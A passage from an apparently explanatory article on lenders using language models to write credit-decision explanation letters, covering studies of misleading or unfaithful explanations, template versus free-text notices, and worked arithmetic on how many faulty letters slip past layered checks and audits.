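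Only the last difference is statistically significant. The others are too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit from the explanations. In the corrupted cases, the researchers had changed past consumption to values that made no sense for the season. The explanations described the resulting SHAP values as if they were normal, and the simulated readers became more likely to call the forecast reliable. An explanation that accurately reports its record can therefore make a bad prediction look sensible.

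In the second experiment, some simulated readers received an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 45.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers given the right explanation and 3.81 for those given none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. This is plausible, but the effect of the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers expect the problem to be larger with people but did not test this.

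People do not seem to be good at noticing unfaithful explanations. Aziz's master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (2026), asked eight people to rate explanations of why software had classified 100 messages as hate speech or not. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of it. Their trust was 96–98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right. Giving the language model SHAP values made its explanations seem slightly more faithful, but didn't help readers tell which ones were faithful.

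Eight people is a very small sample. The measure of faithfulness is also questionable, because it used the words human annotators had marked as the reason for a label, and the software may have relied on different ones. But the result agrees with the experiment by Park and colleagues, whose readers overlooked most omissions even with the source in front of them, so a lender can't count on applicants to report faulty letters.

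A template seems the better choice for a notice that the law requires, because it can state every reason correctly and the evidence for free text doesn't show what a language model would add. Free text could be the better choice for follow-up questions, or for a reader who needs simpler wording than the lender has prepared. In those cases, the lender can keep most of the benefit of free text while preventing the model from changing the reasons and numbers. A lender could also send a generated explanation with the official template notice, so that the applicant can at least compare the two.

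### How many faulty letters remain?

A lender that does use free text needs an estimate of how many errors get past its checks. The following numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 letters and 5% of them are faulty. One check catches 60% of the faulty letters, and a second check examines the letters that passed:

| | Second check catches 70% of the rest | Second check catches 30% of the rest |
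|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters written | 500 | 500 |
| Caught by the first check | 300 | 300 |
| Caught by the second check | 140 | 60 |
| Faulty letters sent | 60 | 140 |

The right-hand column applies if the two checks tend to miss the same errors. Two language models may both overlook a sentence that implies a reason without stating it. The voting experiment in the March 2026 study gives some evidence of this, since all five models were wrong in four of the 18 cases where the majority misread a text. A text rule and a language model probably share fewer weaknesses than two language models do.

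Checks also reject correct letters. If each check rejects 3% of the correct letters it receives, the two together reject about 560 of the 9,500. In the better scenario, they also catch 440 faulty letters, so more than half of the roughly 1,000 rejected letters were correct. If a plainer template letter replaces each rejected one, about one applicant in ten would get the template. A third check would catch more errors, but more applicants would get the template.

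The lender can test how well its checks work by inserting errors on purpose. It takes letters that people have confirmed as correct and makes one change to each, such as swapping two numbers, deleting the second reason, reversing a sign or adding a promise. It then runs the checks on the changed letters to measure how often they catch each type of error, and on the unchanged letters to measure the rate of false alarms.

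Lenders should test both checks on the same letters, because separate success rates don't show how often both checks miss the same letter. Suppose a lender inserts errors into 200 letters. The first check catches 120 of them, and the second catches 140, or 70%. But the first check also caught 116 of those 140, so the second caught only 24 of the 80 letters that the first missed, or 30%. A lender that looked only at the 70% would expect 24 faulty letters to get past both checks, when the real number is 56.

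Errors inserted for a test can be easier to find than real ones, because people tend to insert obvious errors, while a language model's errors often sound reasonable. The test set should therefore also include real faulty letters from earlier audits and records with odd reasons.

The lender also needs to audit a random sample of the letters it has sent. If it examines 300 and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the probability that 300 random letters are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A much higher rate would be unlikely to produce a sample with no faults. If 0.6% of letters were faulty, as in the better scenario above, an audit of 300 would find no faults 16% of the time.

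As a rule of thumb, if auditors check n letters and find no faults, the fault rate is probably below 3/n. To show that fewer than one letter in 1,000 is faulty, the lender would have to check about 3,000 letters and find no faults. This assumes that the auditors compare each letter with its decision record and notice every fault. If they notice only half of the faults, an audit of 300 letters that finds none is compatible with a fault rate of about 2%, or 200 faulty letters in 10,000.
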